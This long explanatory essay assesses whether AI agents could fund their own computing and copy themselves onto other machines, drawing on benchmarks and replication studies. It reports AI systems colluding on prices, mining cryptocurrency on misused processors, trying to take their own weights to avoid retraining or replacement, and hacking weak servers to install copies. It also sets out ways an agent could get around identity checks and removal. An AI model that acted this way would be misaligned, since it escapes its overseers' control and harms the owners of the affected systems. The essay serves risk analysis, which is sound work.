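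Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. People responded to worms by paying researchers to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and installing security updates faster, rather than by restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders made good use of them, partly because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

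Resilience has a large advantage over an off switch because it works no matter who or what caused the harm. Clean indoor air slows the spread of a virus whether its makers used a chatbot, a self-sustaining AI or no AI at all. Countries also have a selfish reason to invest in resilience. RAND argues that the value a country gets from AI will depend on how much benefit is left after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption.

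One argument against relying on resilience is that governments haven't built much of it. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves acknowledge that they don't think the US government is good at this, and they describe its record so far as underwhelming.

A more basic disagreement is about how capable AI will become. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the forecasting group AI Futures Project predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and will end up so capable that arguments about what it can't possibly do become irrelevant. Defences that improve only as fast as government budgets allow would then be far too slow. Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously, but in their first tests expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading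 AI agents wrote. One round of rejections is weak evidence about the next few years, and they plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

Past computer security disasters left nearly everyone alive and institutions functioning, so engineers could study each worm and fix the flaws. This kind of learning is impossible after extinction and difficult after a collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that wear down a society's resilience until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. If that is how it happens, counting on recovery is risky, because the earlier disruptions will have already weakened the society's ability to recover.

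Resilience looks like a good answer to pathogens and cyberattacks, provided governments pay for it and the attacks aren't too far beyond what defenders have seen before. It is a weaker answer to rule by AI systems, because better masks and software updates don't restore people's political power. For infrastructure, resilience means keeping people who can run the grid by hand, and paying them even while an AI system runs it more cheaply. Pendleton and colleagues want operators to adopt resilience measures now, while the money going into AI can still cover the cost and before reversing course becomes too expensive.

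## Earning enough to pay for computing

Resilience would matter less if runaway AI systems soon ran out of money. An agent without a sponsor has to earn enough to pay for its computing power from the start, unless it steals it.

Qu and colleagues express this as a break-even condition. An agent is self-funding over some period, such as a week, if

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

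E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect on average. The costs are, in order, inference (running the model), tools, rented servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

An agent that uses a developer's model pays for each token, or word fragment, that the model reads or writes, so each failed attempt adds to its bill. An agent that runs an open-weight model on a rented server pays the same rent whether it succeeds, fails or sits idle. Its inference and cloud costs are largely one bill, and failures lower its revenue.

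### What one copy costs to run

The table gives rough costs for an agent that works around the clock. The two rental prices are round-number assumptions, because real prices vary by seller and by week. The figure for the model MiniMax M2.5 comes from its developer, the Chinese company MiniMax, and is cited by Qu and colleagues. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, or about $35 an hour (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*).

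| Model and hardware | Per hour | Per day | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model on one rented graphics processor | $0.50 (assumed) | $12 | $360 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | about $1 | $24 | $720 |
| Large open-weight model on a server with eight data-centre processors | $24 (assumed) | $576 | $17,280 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, paid for by the token | about $35 | about $850 | about $25,500 |

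If the agent also spends $5 a day on tools and storage and $1 on transaction fees, it must earn $18 a day ($126 a week) to break even with the small model and $582 a day ($4,074 a week) with the large one. It pays for the whole rented server even if it has only one customer, but a server can handle many requests at once, so an agent with plenty of customers could spread the larger bill over dozens of jobs.

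The bill also depends on the model's effort setting. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on a coding test at its "High" setting and $44.70 at the maximum. It scored lower at the maximum than at the setting just below. An agent that always runs at maximum effort could easily lose money on work it can do.

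### Freelance work

The best evidence on paid work comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a test built from 240 projects that real clients paid freelancers on the platform Upwork to do, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and paid $632.60, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. For each project, three human reviewers compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

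When the test came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Claude Fable 5 model reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the newest figures: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

An agent breaks even when its success rate equals its cost per attempt divided by the fee. The Center for AI Safety let most models spend up to $50 per project, and Fable 5 up to $150 because Fable 5's tokens cost more. The next table compares those caps with each model's expected fee per attempt. It assumes that clients pay the original price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, and that Fable 5.2 has the same cap as Fable 5.

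| Model | Success rate | Expected fee, average project ($632.60) | Expected fee, median project ($200) | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $13 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 | $83 | $150 (assumed) |

On average-priced projects, Fable 5.2 would earn well above its costs, while Fable 5 would have lost money if it had spent its whole budget. On a typical $200 project, even Fable 5.2 would lose money if it spent its whole budget. The true costs are probably lower, because the testers set the budgets so that most projects would finish without using them up.

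The calculation also assumes that a model succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. There is some evidence for this, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. A real agent could also choose its jobs. Scale Labs found that early successes were mostly in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, so an agent that bid only on those might have made money well before the overall score was high.

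But it would first have to win the bid. The test leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with clients, and it gives each agent a complete brief with all the files. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do a whole job. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tried models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models earned 65% of the available marks. Clients don't usually pay for incomplete work. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

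Agents are also poor judges of their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that matched human reviewers on older models but overrated the newer GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make and deliver an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a malformed block. A human client who opened the file would notice and probably leave a bad review.

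If an agent can do a job with a model that anyone can rent, the client can rent the model too, so competition should push the price of that job down towards the cost of the computing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is already shifting, with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. The fees in the Remote Labor Index come from an earlier market, so they may be a poor guide to what an agent could charge next year. But a self-funding agent has no shareholders and doesn't pay for housing, so it can survive at a price that leaves no profit, which most of its human competitors can't.

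### Agents that run shops

An agent that runs a business doesn't have to bid for every job, but it has to buy stock, set prices and deal with suppliers for months. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, built Vending-Bench to simulate this. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and its score is the average of five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten daily payments. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds.

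Andon Labs has also made agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes one such simulation, in which three models ran rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms. They soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, so an agent that made money this way outside a simulation might be fined or have its account closed.

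The running costs are large compared with these balances. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a solo run takes 60 to 100 million output tokens. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, that output costs $2,400 to $4,000, not counting the text the model reads. At the $100 per million quoted in the agent's instructions, it would cost $6,000 to $10,000. A final balance of $11,182 would therefore be much smaller after paying for the model, unless that bill has already been deducted.

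Real shops have been harder to run. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop, where it could research suppliers, set prices and answer customers. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase lost money through mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit. The second phase went better, but the team had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra AI roles all at once, so nobody can say which change helped.

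By August 2025, there were seven such machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decide what to stock, where to buy it and what to charge. People restock the machines and sometimes help with orders, and Andon Labs charges the agents a fee for this work. Charging the fee is sensible because it includes at least some of the human help in the accounts. However, the customers are unusual. People who work on AI may buy a drink from an AI's machine because they find it funny, and they are more likely than most people to try to talk it into a discount.

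Andon Labs has since tested an agent called Mona as the manager of a physical shop. Mona made sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, or between $4,000 and $5,000, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*. It also lost money on an event held for publicity, as a human shopkeeper might. We can't tell from the sales figure alone whether Mona covered the cost of stock and rent, let alone the cost of running the model.

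### Publishing, trading and crime

Publishing is perhaps the easiest way for an agent that costs little to run to earn money. Qu and colleagues cite a developer, Luis Benavides, whose agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. That would cover the small model's $126 weekly bill, but only about a twentieth of the large model's. The figures come from Benavides's own LinkedIn post and cover only one week. Advertising platforms and search engines also have good reason to stop paying for mass-produced text once they notice it.

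An agent needs capital to trade. If it made a steady 10% a year after fees, which most professional investors would envy, it would need about $66,000 to pay for the small model and $2.1 million for the large one. Qu and colleagues list several research projects on trading agents, but any edge an agent finds using a widely available model is also available to trading firms, which have faster connections and more money.

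Other agents earn money from publicity. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, is the best-known example. Most agents of this type depend on issuing "meme coins", cryptocurrency tokens whose price is based on little besides attention. Qu and colleagues consider these agents fragile because one change in a platform's rules could end their income. The public will also pay for only a limited number of AI celebrities, so the success of the first is weak evidence that many more could get rich the same way.

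Crime can help an agent break even by raising its income and lowering its costs. Fraud can bring in more per attempt than honest work, and a criminal agent doesn't need satisfied customers. Stealing computing power removes most of the costs. An agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba has already mined cryptocurrency on processors that its developers had provided for something else. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent with the goal of steady revenue could drift into crime without anyone intending it, because crime earned more in its earlier attempts. They expect alignment training to make this less likely but not to rule it out.

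Earning money through crime carries risks that are hard to estimate. Victims complain, banks reverse payments, and investigators start looking for the server. An agent might break even on fraud one month and lose everything the next. But crime depends less on the quality of freelance work than any other source of income, so low scores on the Remote Labor Index give little reassurance that an agent couldn't support itself this way.

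### What sales figures leave out

In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods, and complained that the field had no comprehensive tests that measure revenue and running costs together. Most published successes are reported as gross revenue, often without what the developer spent on tokens, how many agents failed before one succeeded, or how much time people spent helping it when it got stuck.

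Supervision can easily be the largest cost left out. Suppose an agent with the small model earns $200 a week and its developer spends three hours a week fixing it. At $50 an hour, the developer's time is worth $150, which turns a surplus of $74 into a loss of $76. The developer may not mind, because the project is a hobby. But if the developer lost interest, the agent would have to fix itself or stop earning.

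An agent that meets the break-even condition makes money on average, but it can still go broke after a few early failures, so its starting capital matters. Suppose an agent has $600, spends $150 per freelance project and succeeds as often as Fable 5.2. On average-priced projects it should make about $111 per attempt. But it will run out of money if its first four attempts fail, and the chance of that is 0.587⁴, or about 12%. With Fable 5's success rate, the chance would be about 50%. Somebody has to supply the starting money, and supplying more makes the agent much more likely to survive.

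Many supposedly independent agents sell through an account that a person opened, and that person can change the password. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself. In the first, the copies share a wallet with the developer, who can stop them by withdrawing the money. In the second, each copy has a private wallet and pays the developer a share of its surplus as a kind of tax. In the third, each copy keeps everything it earns. Qu and colleagues expect the first two to appear earlier because developers profit from them. If so, the first agents to cover their costs will probably still have an owner, though under the tax arrangement the owner may not be able to cut off the money.

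### Identity checks and machine payments

An AI agent can't open an ordinary bank account, because the law in most countries requires banks to check who their customers are, and an agent has no identity documents. Cloud companies are usually less strict, but the payment card and phone number that many of them ask for also lead back to a person or a firm.

Cryptocurrency solves part of the problem, since some hosts and some sellers of model access, such as OpenRouter, accept it. New payment systems such as x402 also make it easier for software to pay. With x402, a website responds to a request with a price, and the agent's program pays it in cryptocurrency before receiving the page or service, without anyone filling in a form. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed more for agents that shop on someone's behalf, and relies on signed records of what that person authorised. An agent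 without a sponsor would have nobody to sign those records, so x402 probably helps it more.

These systems mostly help an agent hold and spend money. Earning it is harder, because most customers pay by card or bank transfer. Freelance platforms pay workers through accounts held under a name, and the large exchanges that turn dollars into cryptocurrency also check identities. An agent could limit itself to customers who already use cryptocurrency, but that market is much smaller and has quite a lot of fraud.

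An AI agent could lose access to the money in its cryptocurrency wallet. Many payments use stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to exchange for dollars, and the large issuers can freeze the coins at a particular address. An agent could avoid this by holding bitcoin, but the price might fall by a third and leave it unable to pay for computing.

The simplest way for an agent to get around an identity check is to find a human partner. Qu and colleagues note that agents can already hire people for physical tasks through the site RentaHuman, and some people would surely lend their name to a profitable agent for a share of the income. The agent would then depend on a person again, but less than it would on a sponsor, because it could replace a partner who quit, and the partner would lose income by reporting it. The police could still trace the partner and begin an investigation there.

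### Three days of work and a year of business

AI agents can now work alone for much longer than when the idea of autonomous replication and adaptation first appeared. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours, or about three and a half days of a programmer's work, on difficult tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. METR estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach a 160-hour working month in about nine months and a 2,000-hour working year in less than two years.

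A long time horizon on METR's tasks would not show that an agent could run a company for a year. The median project in the Remote Labor Index takes a person 11.5 hours, well under 27 hours, and the best model still fails at most of the projects. The Center for AI Safety found that time horizons fit its freelance projects poorly. A skilled person can quickly transcribe a piece of music, which current agents can't do, while agents can finish in minutes some coding that takes a person hours. METR's tasks are largely software, where longer tasks do tend to be harder.

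Long tasks are also much easier when the answer can be checked. A programming agent can run the tests, see that something broke and try again, using some extra tokens. A shopkeeper who overprices the stock may learn of it only weeks later from poor sales, and can't repeat the month with different prices. Suppliers, customers and competitors are also looking for weaknesses, as the discount-hunters in Project Vend were. Qu and colleagues add that a small error in the first week can distort every later decision, because agents build on their own earlier output. They also note that agents that rewrite their own strategies sometimes get worse at things they could already do.

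A 50% chance of success on each task is a poor basis for a business. If a company had to complete ten such tasks in a row, and any failure were fatal, it would survive about once in a thousand tries. Most mistakes in business aren't fatal, so the real odds depend on whether the agent notices its mistakes while it can still afford to fix them.

An agent may not need to trade for a year without a break, though. Qu and colleagues point out that it could be profitable in one narrow field, or only now and then. A person whose business earns nothing for six months still has to pay for food and housing, but an agent could save its files to cheap storage, give up the expensive server, and leave a small scheduled program to restart it when computing gets cheaper or a better open-weight model comes out. Until then, it might cost a few dollars a month to maintain.

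## Copying onto other machines

An agent that saves its files to cheap storage and later starts up on a different server has moved itself in a small way. But if a person has to find that server or install the model on it, the agent isn't yet self-hosting. Several teams have tested how much of this work AI models can do alone. The models have improved quickly, though most tests made the job easier than it would be outside a laboratory.

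### The stages of replication

To replicate, an agent needs the weights and a machine that can run them. It then has to get the model working on that machine, and the copy has to be able to do all of this again.

An agent can download the weights of an open-weight model, but not those of a closed model that it uses over the internet. File size is a smaller obstacle than lack of access to the weights. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, is about 119 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second, which is ordinary for a data centre, could transfer it in about 16 minutes. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would need about 13 hours.

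A person can give the agent a machine, or the agent can rent one or break into one. The machine needs enough memory to hold the model, and most of the world's computers don't have enough for a large one.

Many attempts fail at the step of getting the model to run. The software has to match the machine's processor, drivers and operating system, and even experienced programmers can spend an afternoon fixing errors. A programmer writing a conventional worm has to prepare in advance for each kind of machine it will reach, but an AI agent can read the error message and try something else.

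The copy also needs the scaffolding and the instructions, and it has to be capable enough to use them. If a strong model installs a much weaker one, the weaker model may not be able to make another copy.

An agent has to get through every stage to replicate, so the probabilities multiply. An agent with an 80% chance at each of four stages would succeed 41% of the time, and one with a 60% chance at each would succeed 13% of the time. High scores on separate stages can therefore make replication look closer than it is.

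### The Fudan studies and RepliBench

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, could replicate themselves. They counted a trial as a success if a running AI system, without human help, created a separate system that had the same functions and stayed running. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. In March 2025, the team reported that 11 of 32 systems had succeeded, some of them using models with only 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer.

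Critics objected that the agents hadn't escaped from anything and had done little more than copy files, start a program and fix minor errors on a machine where they already had permission to do so. The objection is correct, and it means the studies only cover the installation stage. Installation still matters for open-weight models, because anyone who rents a server can give a model those permissions.

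The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wanted to detect early whether models could copy themselves onto other machines, because replication might be especially hard to reverse. It thought the consequences could range from something like a malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's control, installing them on new hardware and staying there for long periods. None of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded on many of the components. The models did worse at passing identity checks and at setting up copies that would keep running.

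In 15 of the 20 task families, the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous standard, since an agent that succeeds on only 6.7% of attempts meets it. Its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. Ten attempts are realistic for installing software, where an agent can start again after a failure, but less so for an identity check, where a few failures might get the account closed.

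*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's later finding that success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. But RepliBench scores each task separately, so these figures don't measure how often one agent could complete the whole process.

### Breaking in and then copying

Air and colleagues, at the non-profit Palisade Research, tested the whole process. Each run used two machines on an isolated network. One held the agent and the files of a Qwen model, and the other ran a website that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. They gave the agent the target's address and told it to break in and set up a working copy of the model there. Nobody helped the agent during the run. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

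The next table gives the results for the first target. Many models sometimes refused to take part, so the last two columns show the success rate excluding and including refusals.

| Model doing the work | Working copies | Rate, leaving out refusals | Rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
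| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense if the worry is someone who wants the model to replicate, because that person can remove the safety training from an open-weight model. Air and colleagues also found that the refusals were inconsistent. The last column is more relevant to an ordinary user who simply asks. The samples are small either way. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

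Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target machine in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight, and only two of those copies worked. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs, transferred the weights in all 35 and produced 29 working copies. Almost all of the improvement was in transferring and installing the model, which critics of the Fudan studies had thought trivial. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released considerably stronger models, which would probably do better on the same test.

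The Claude and GPT models, including Opus 4.6, had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. If Opus 4.6 made 100 attempts, it would install about 81 copies of Qwen. If each copy then made one attempt at a similar target, they would produce about 15 more at Qwen's 19% success rate, and fewer if some refused. A closed model that wanted to preserve its own aims would gain little from installing another developer's model, except that it could leave instructions for the new model.

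The Qwen models did copy themselves, which makes their lower scores more significant. Qwen3.6-27B scored higher than Qwen3.5-122B, which is more than four times its size, though the two used different scaffolding. The smaller model runs on one data-centre processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and Air and colleagues say the model would also fit on high-end consumer hardware.

They also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. Among runs that started from a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B, 9% produced another working copy at the second step and 6% did at the third, with a different kind of target at each step. If an agent and its descendants each made a single attempt, the chance of completing all three steps would be 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or roughly one in a thousand. A copy that could keep trying would succeed much more often, provided nobody noticed the failed attempts.

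In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and then to India, with each copy launching the next. The whole chain ran from a single prompt and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued. The demonstration shows that an unbroken chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. The researchers had also rented all four machines, made three of them vulnerable and arranged for each copy to find the next target at the same address.

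According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thought the research had value but that its results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Air and colleagues make similar points, noting that each of their targets had one easy flaw, had no firewall or intrusion detection, and offered a much shorter route to full control than real websites usually do.

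Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding suitable targets. A target must be reachable from the internet, be vulnerable to an attack the model can carry out, and have a graphics processor large enough to run the model. Few servers currently meet all three conditions, and the researchers didn't test whether an agent could find such servers.

Research from June 2026 removed some of this help. According to Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), it showed that AI agents can spread like a worm across a cluster of graphics processors by scanning their network, breaking into a machine and copying model weights to it. The prototype virus from Toronto and Cambridge spreads the same way. But searching a cluster is much easier than searching the internet, because so many of the cluster's machines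 have the hardware the model needs.

### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman, who work on Anthropic's team for testing severe risks, asked whether a replicating model needs such expensive hardware. Their study, published on October 12, 2026, examines cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. These devices are far more common than servers with large graphics processors, and often less secure. Zhou and Freeman concluded that small models may be able to replicate on them within months.

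*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese technology report by 量子位, describes the study's first experiment. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, had to get another model, Llama 3.1 8B, running on unfamiliar hardware. The machines included a Mac, a small Nvidia circuit board and a computer with a gaming graphics card. Qwen succeeded on eight of the nine types of hardware.

Small models also improved at this job when they left notes for later copies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and the best later generation 84%. The weights didn't change, so the improvement came entirely from the notes. A population of AI agents could in principle get better at installing itself as it spread, whereas a conventional worm usually improves only when somebody rewrites it.

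The second experiment tested whether a useful model could run on very poor hardware. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes at about $55 each, or $825 in total. Each box has 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the model they chose, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights. They divided the model among the boxes, so that each box did part of the calculation and passed the result on. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second.

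At that speed, the boxes need about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words). They would take between five and eight years to complete Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of shopkeeping and requires 60 to 100 million output tokens. If an agent needed 50,000 tokens to break into a new device and install a copy, which is only a guess, each device would take a day and a half. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to need days to double.

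Speed also limits what a large population could do. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, included more than two million machines at its peak, mostly television boxes and cheap routers. The researchers estimate, according to 量子位, that this many devices, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model but do only about as much work as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors. A server with eight of these processors rents for $24 an hour, so the same capacity would cost $120 an hour. Criminals who just want computing power therefore have little reason to build such a network. Its advantage is that closing one account or one building would not shut it down.

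People set up the 15 boxes by hand, so this experiment shows that the hardware is sufficient but not that a model could spread to it. The boxes also shared a local network, whereas devices in different homes would have to exchange every intermediate result over the internet, which would probably be slower still.

A smaller model could fit on a single machine, but it would make more mistakes. After reading the study, the writer Adrian Saxton put a Gemma model with 1 billion weights on the 4-gigabyte computer that controls the lights at home, then gave it three rules and a list of three devices (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The model followed the rules but tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. One evening's test of one model is weak evidence, but it suggests why a population of very small agents might struggle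 to install software on unfamiliar machines.

The third experiment came closest to actual replication. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall that kept the test off the internet. They planted an AI worm on one machine, with instructions to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

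Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimated how quickly small models have been improving and projected that, at the same rate, one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate and expect that small replicators could become possible soon afterwards.

Palisade's results give the projection some support. Qwen3.5-35B produced no working copies in 25 runs, and its successor of the same size produced four in 31, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The test is also simplified, so a small model that matched GLM-5.2 on it would still have to break into real devices.

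### "Engineered to succeed"

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and chief executive of the software company CIQ, wrote that the study showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He pointed out that the researchers' own testing software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what its headline suggested. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

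Zhou and Freeman had conceded much of this in the study. They describe the missing login as a reason to treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". News coverage included at least some of these caveats. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), for example, notes that the researchers had simplified the tests and removed some security steps.

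The agent entered unsecured machines and was told to spread, so Kurtzer is right that the study doesn't show it can break into secured machines or would choose to spread on its own. But these objections are weaker as reasons to dismiss the study, because Palisade had already tested break-ins and a criminal could give an agent the instruction to spread.

The objection about self-replication is more serious. GLM-5.2 was too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed everything from there. It installed a model with 8 billion weights, but models that small couldn't complete the process in Anthropic's own tests, so the copies could not have carried on without GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman warn of a replicator with no central point to shut off, but switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the worm they tested from spreading.

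The results on unfamiliar hardware are useful evidence about installation, which had stopped most of the older models in Palisade's tests. But they don't show a model that both fits on a cheap device and can spread from it. Palisade's Qwen models could make further copies but needed a large graphics processor, and although Anthropic's television boxes could run a model, they had none that could spread by itself. The threat that Zhou and Freeman describe requires a single model that can do both, and their projection is essentially a forecast of when such a model will exist.

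### Outside the laboratory

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found evidence of AI systems keeping themselves running, but only in laboratory settings. Before 2026, researchers had generally tested break-ins and copying separately, or given the agent access to the new machine in advance. In laboratory experiments after the report, Palisade combined the break-in and the copying in one process and showed that a copy could make another copy, and Anthropic showed that a fairly capable model can run on hardware that costs less than a laptop.

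The later experiments did not change the report's finding about where the evidence comes from. They also provide little evidence about persistence in the ordinary sense of lasting a long time. Palisade's longest unbroken chain ran for less than three hours, on machines whose owners did not intend to remove it until the test was over. An agent on somebody else's server would have to survive software updates, restarts and an administrator who might investigate heavy use of the graphics processor. None of these tests measured how quickly copies could spread compared with how quickly people could remove them.

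The evidence also doesn't cover well-defended targets. Air and colleagues argue that hacking ability is advancing separately, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited real flaws and got out of its test environment but didn't move any weights. An agent that replicates has to break in, transfer a very large file, and run the target's processor hard for hours, which gives a competent security team far more to notice than simple password theft. Air and colleagues agree that such activity is detectable in principle but warn that large transfers and busy processors are routine at companies that work with AI.

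In most of these tests, people also told the agents to replicate. Evidence on whether models tend to do so unprompted comes from other experiments, which Air and colleagues summarise. In one, Zhang and colleagues gave AI agents access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. This is less alarming than it sounds, because starting extra copies of a program is a normal way to keep a busy service running.

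Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When they gave it the opportunity, the model tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Meinke and colleagues likewise found that some leading models tried to copy their weights to an outside server after reading that they would be replaced. In both cases, the researchers created the situation that prompted the attempt. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests up to 2025, even as the models became much better at the tasks.

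No experiment has shown an AI system copying itself, without human help or instruction, onto well-defended computers that it found for itself. However, a person has to give the instruction only once. In Palisade's chain across three continents, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, so the agents could have continued after the person who wrote it was no longer involved. An agent can therefore become self-hosting even if it needs a person to start it, but not if it needs a person to find it an unprotected machine each time.

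The remaining elements will be difficult to test properly. A fully realistic experiment would release a replicating agent onto computers without their owners' consent, which would be illegal in most countries and might be impossible to undo. Researchers can instead build better-defended test networks, hide the targets among thousands of ordinary machines and pay a security team to hunt for the copies. Until they do, the 81% success rate on an easy target doesn't rule out a rate close to zero on a difficult one.

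## Spreading faster than copies can be removed

A copy running on somebody else's computer may not last long, because an administrator, a hosting company or the police can remove it. A population of copies survives only if it replaces the ones it loses.

### The persistence condition

Let N be the number of running copies, b the rate at which each copy makes new ones and d the rate at which people remove them, both per day. Then

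dN/dt = (b − d) × N, which gives N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

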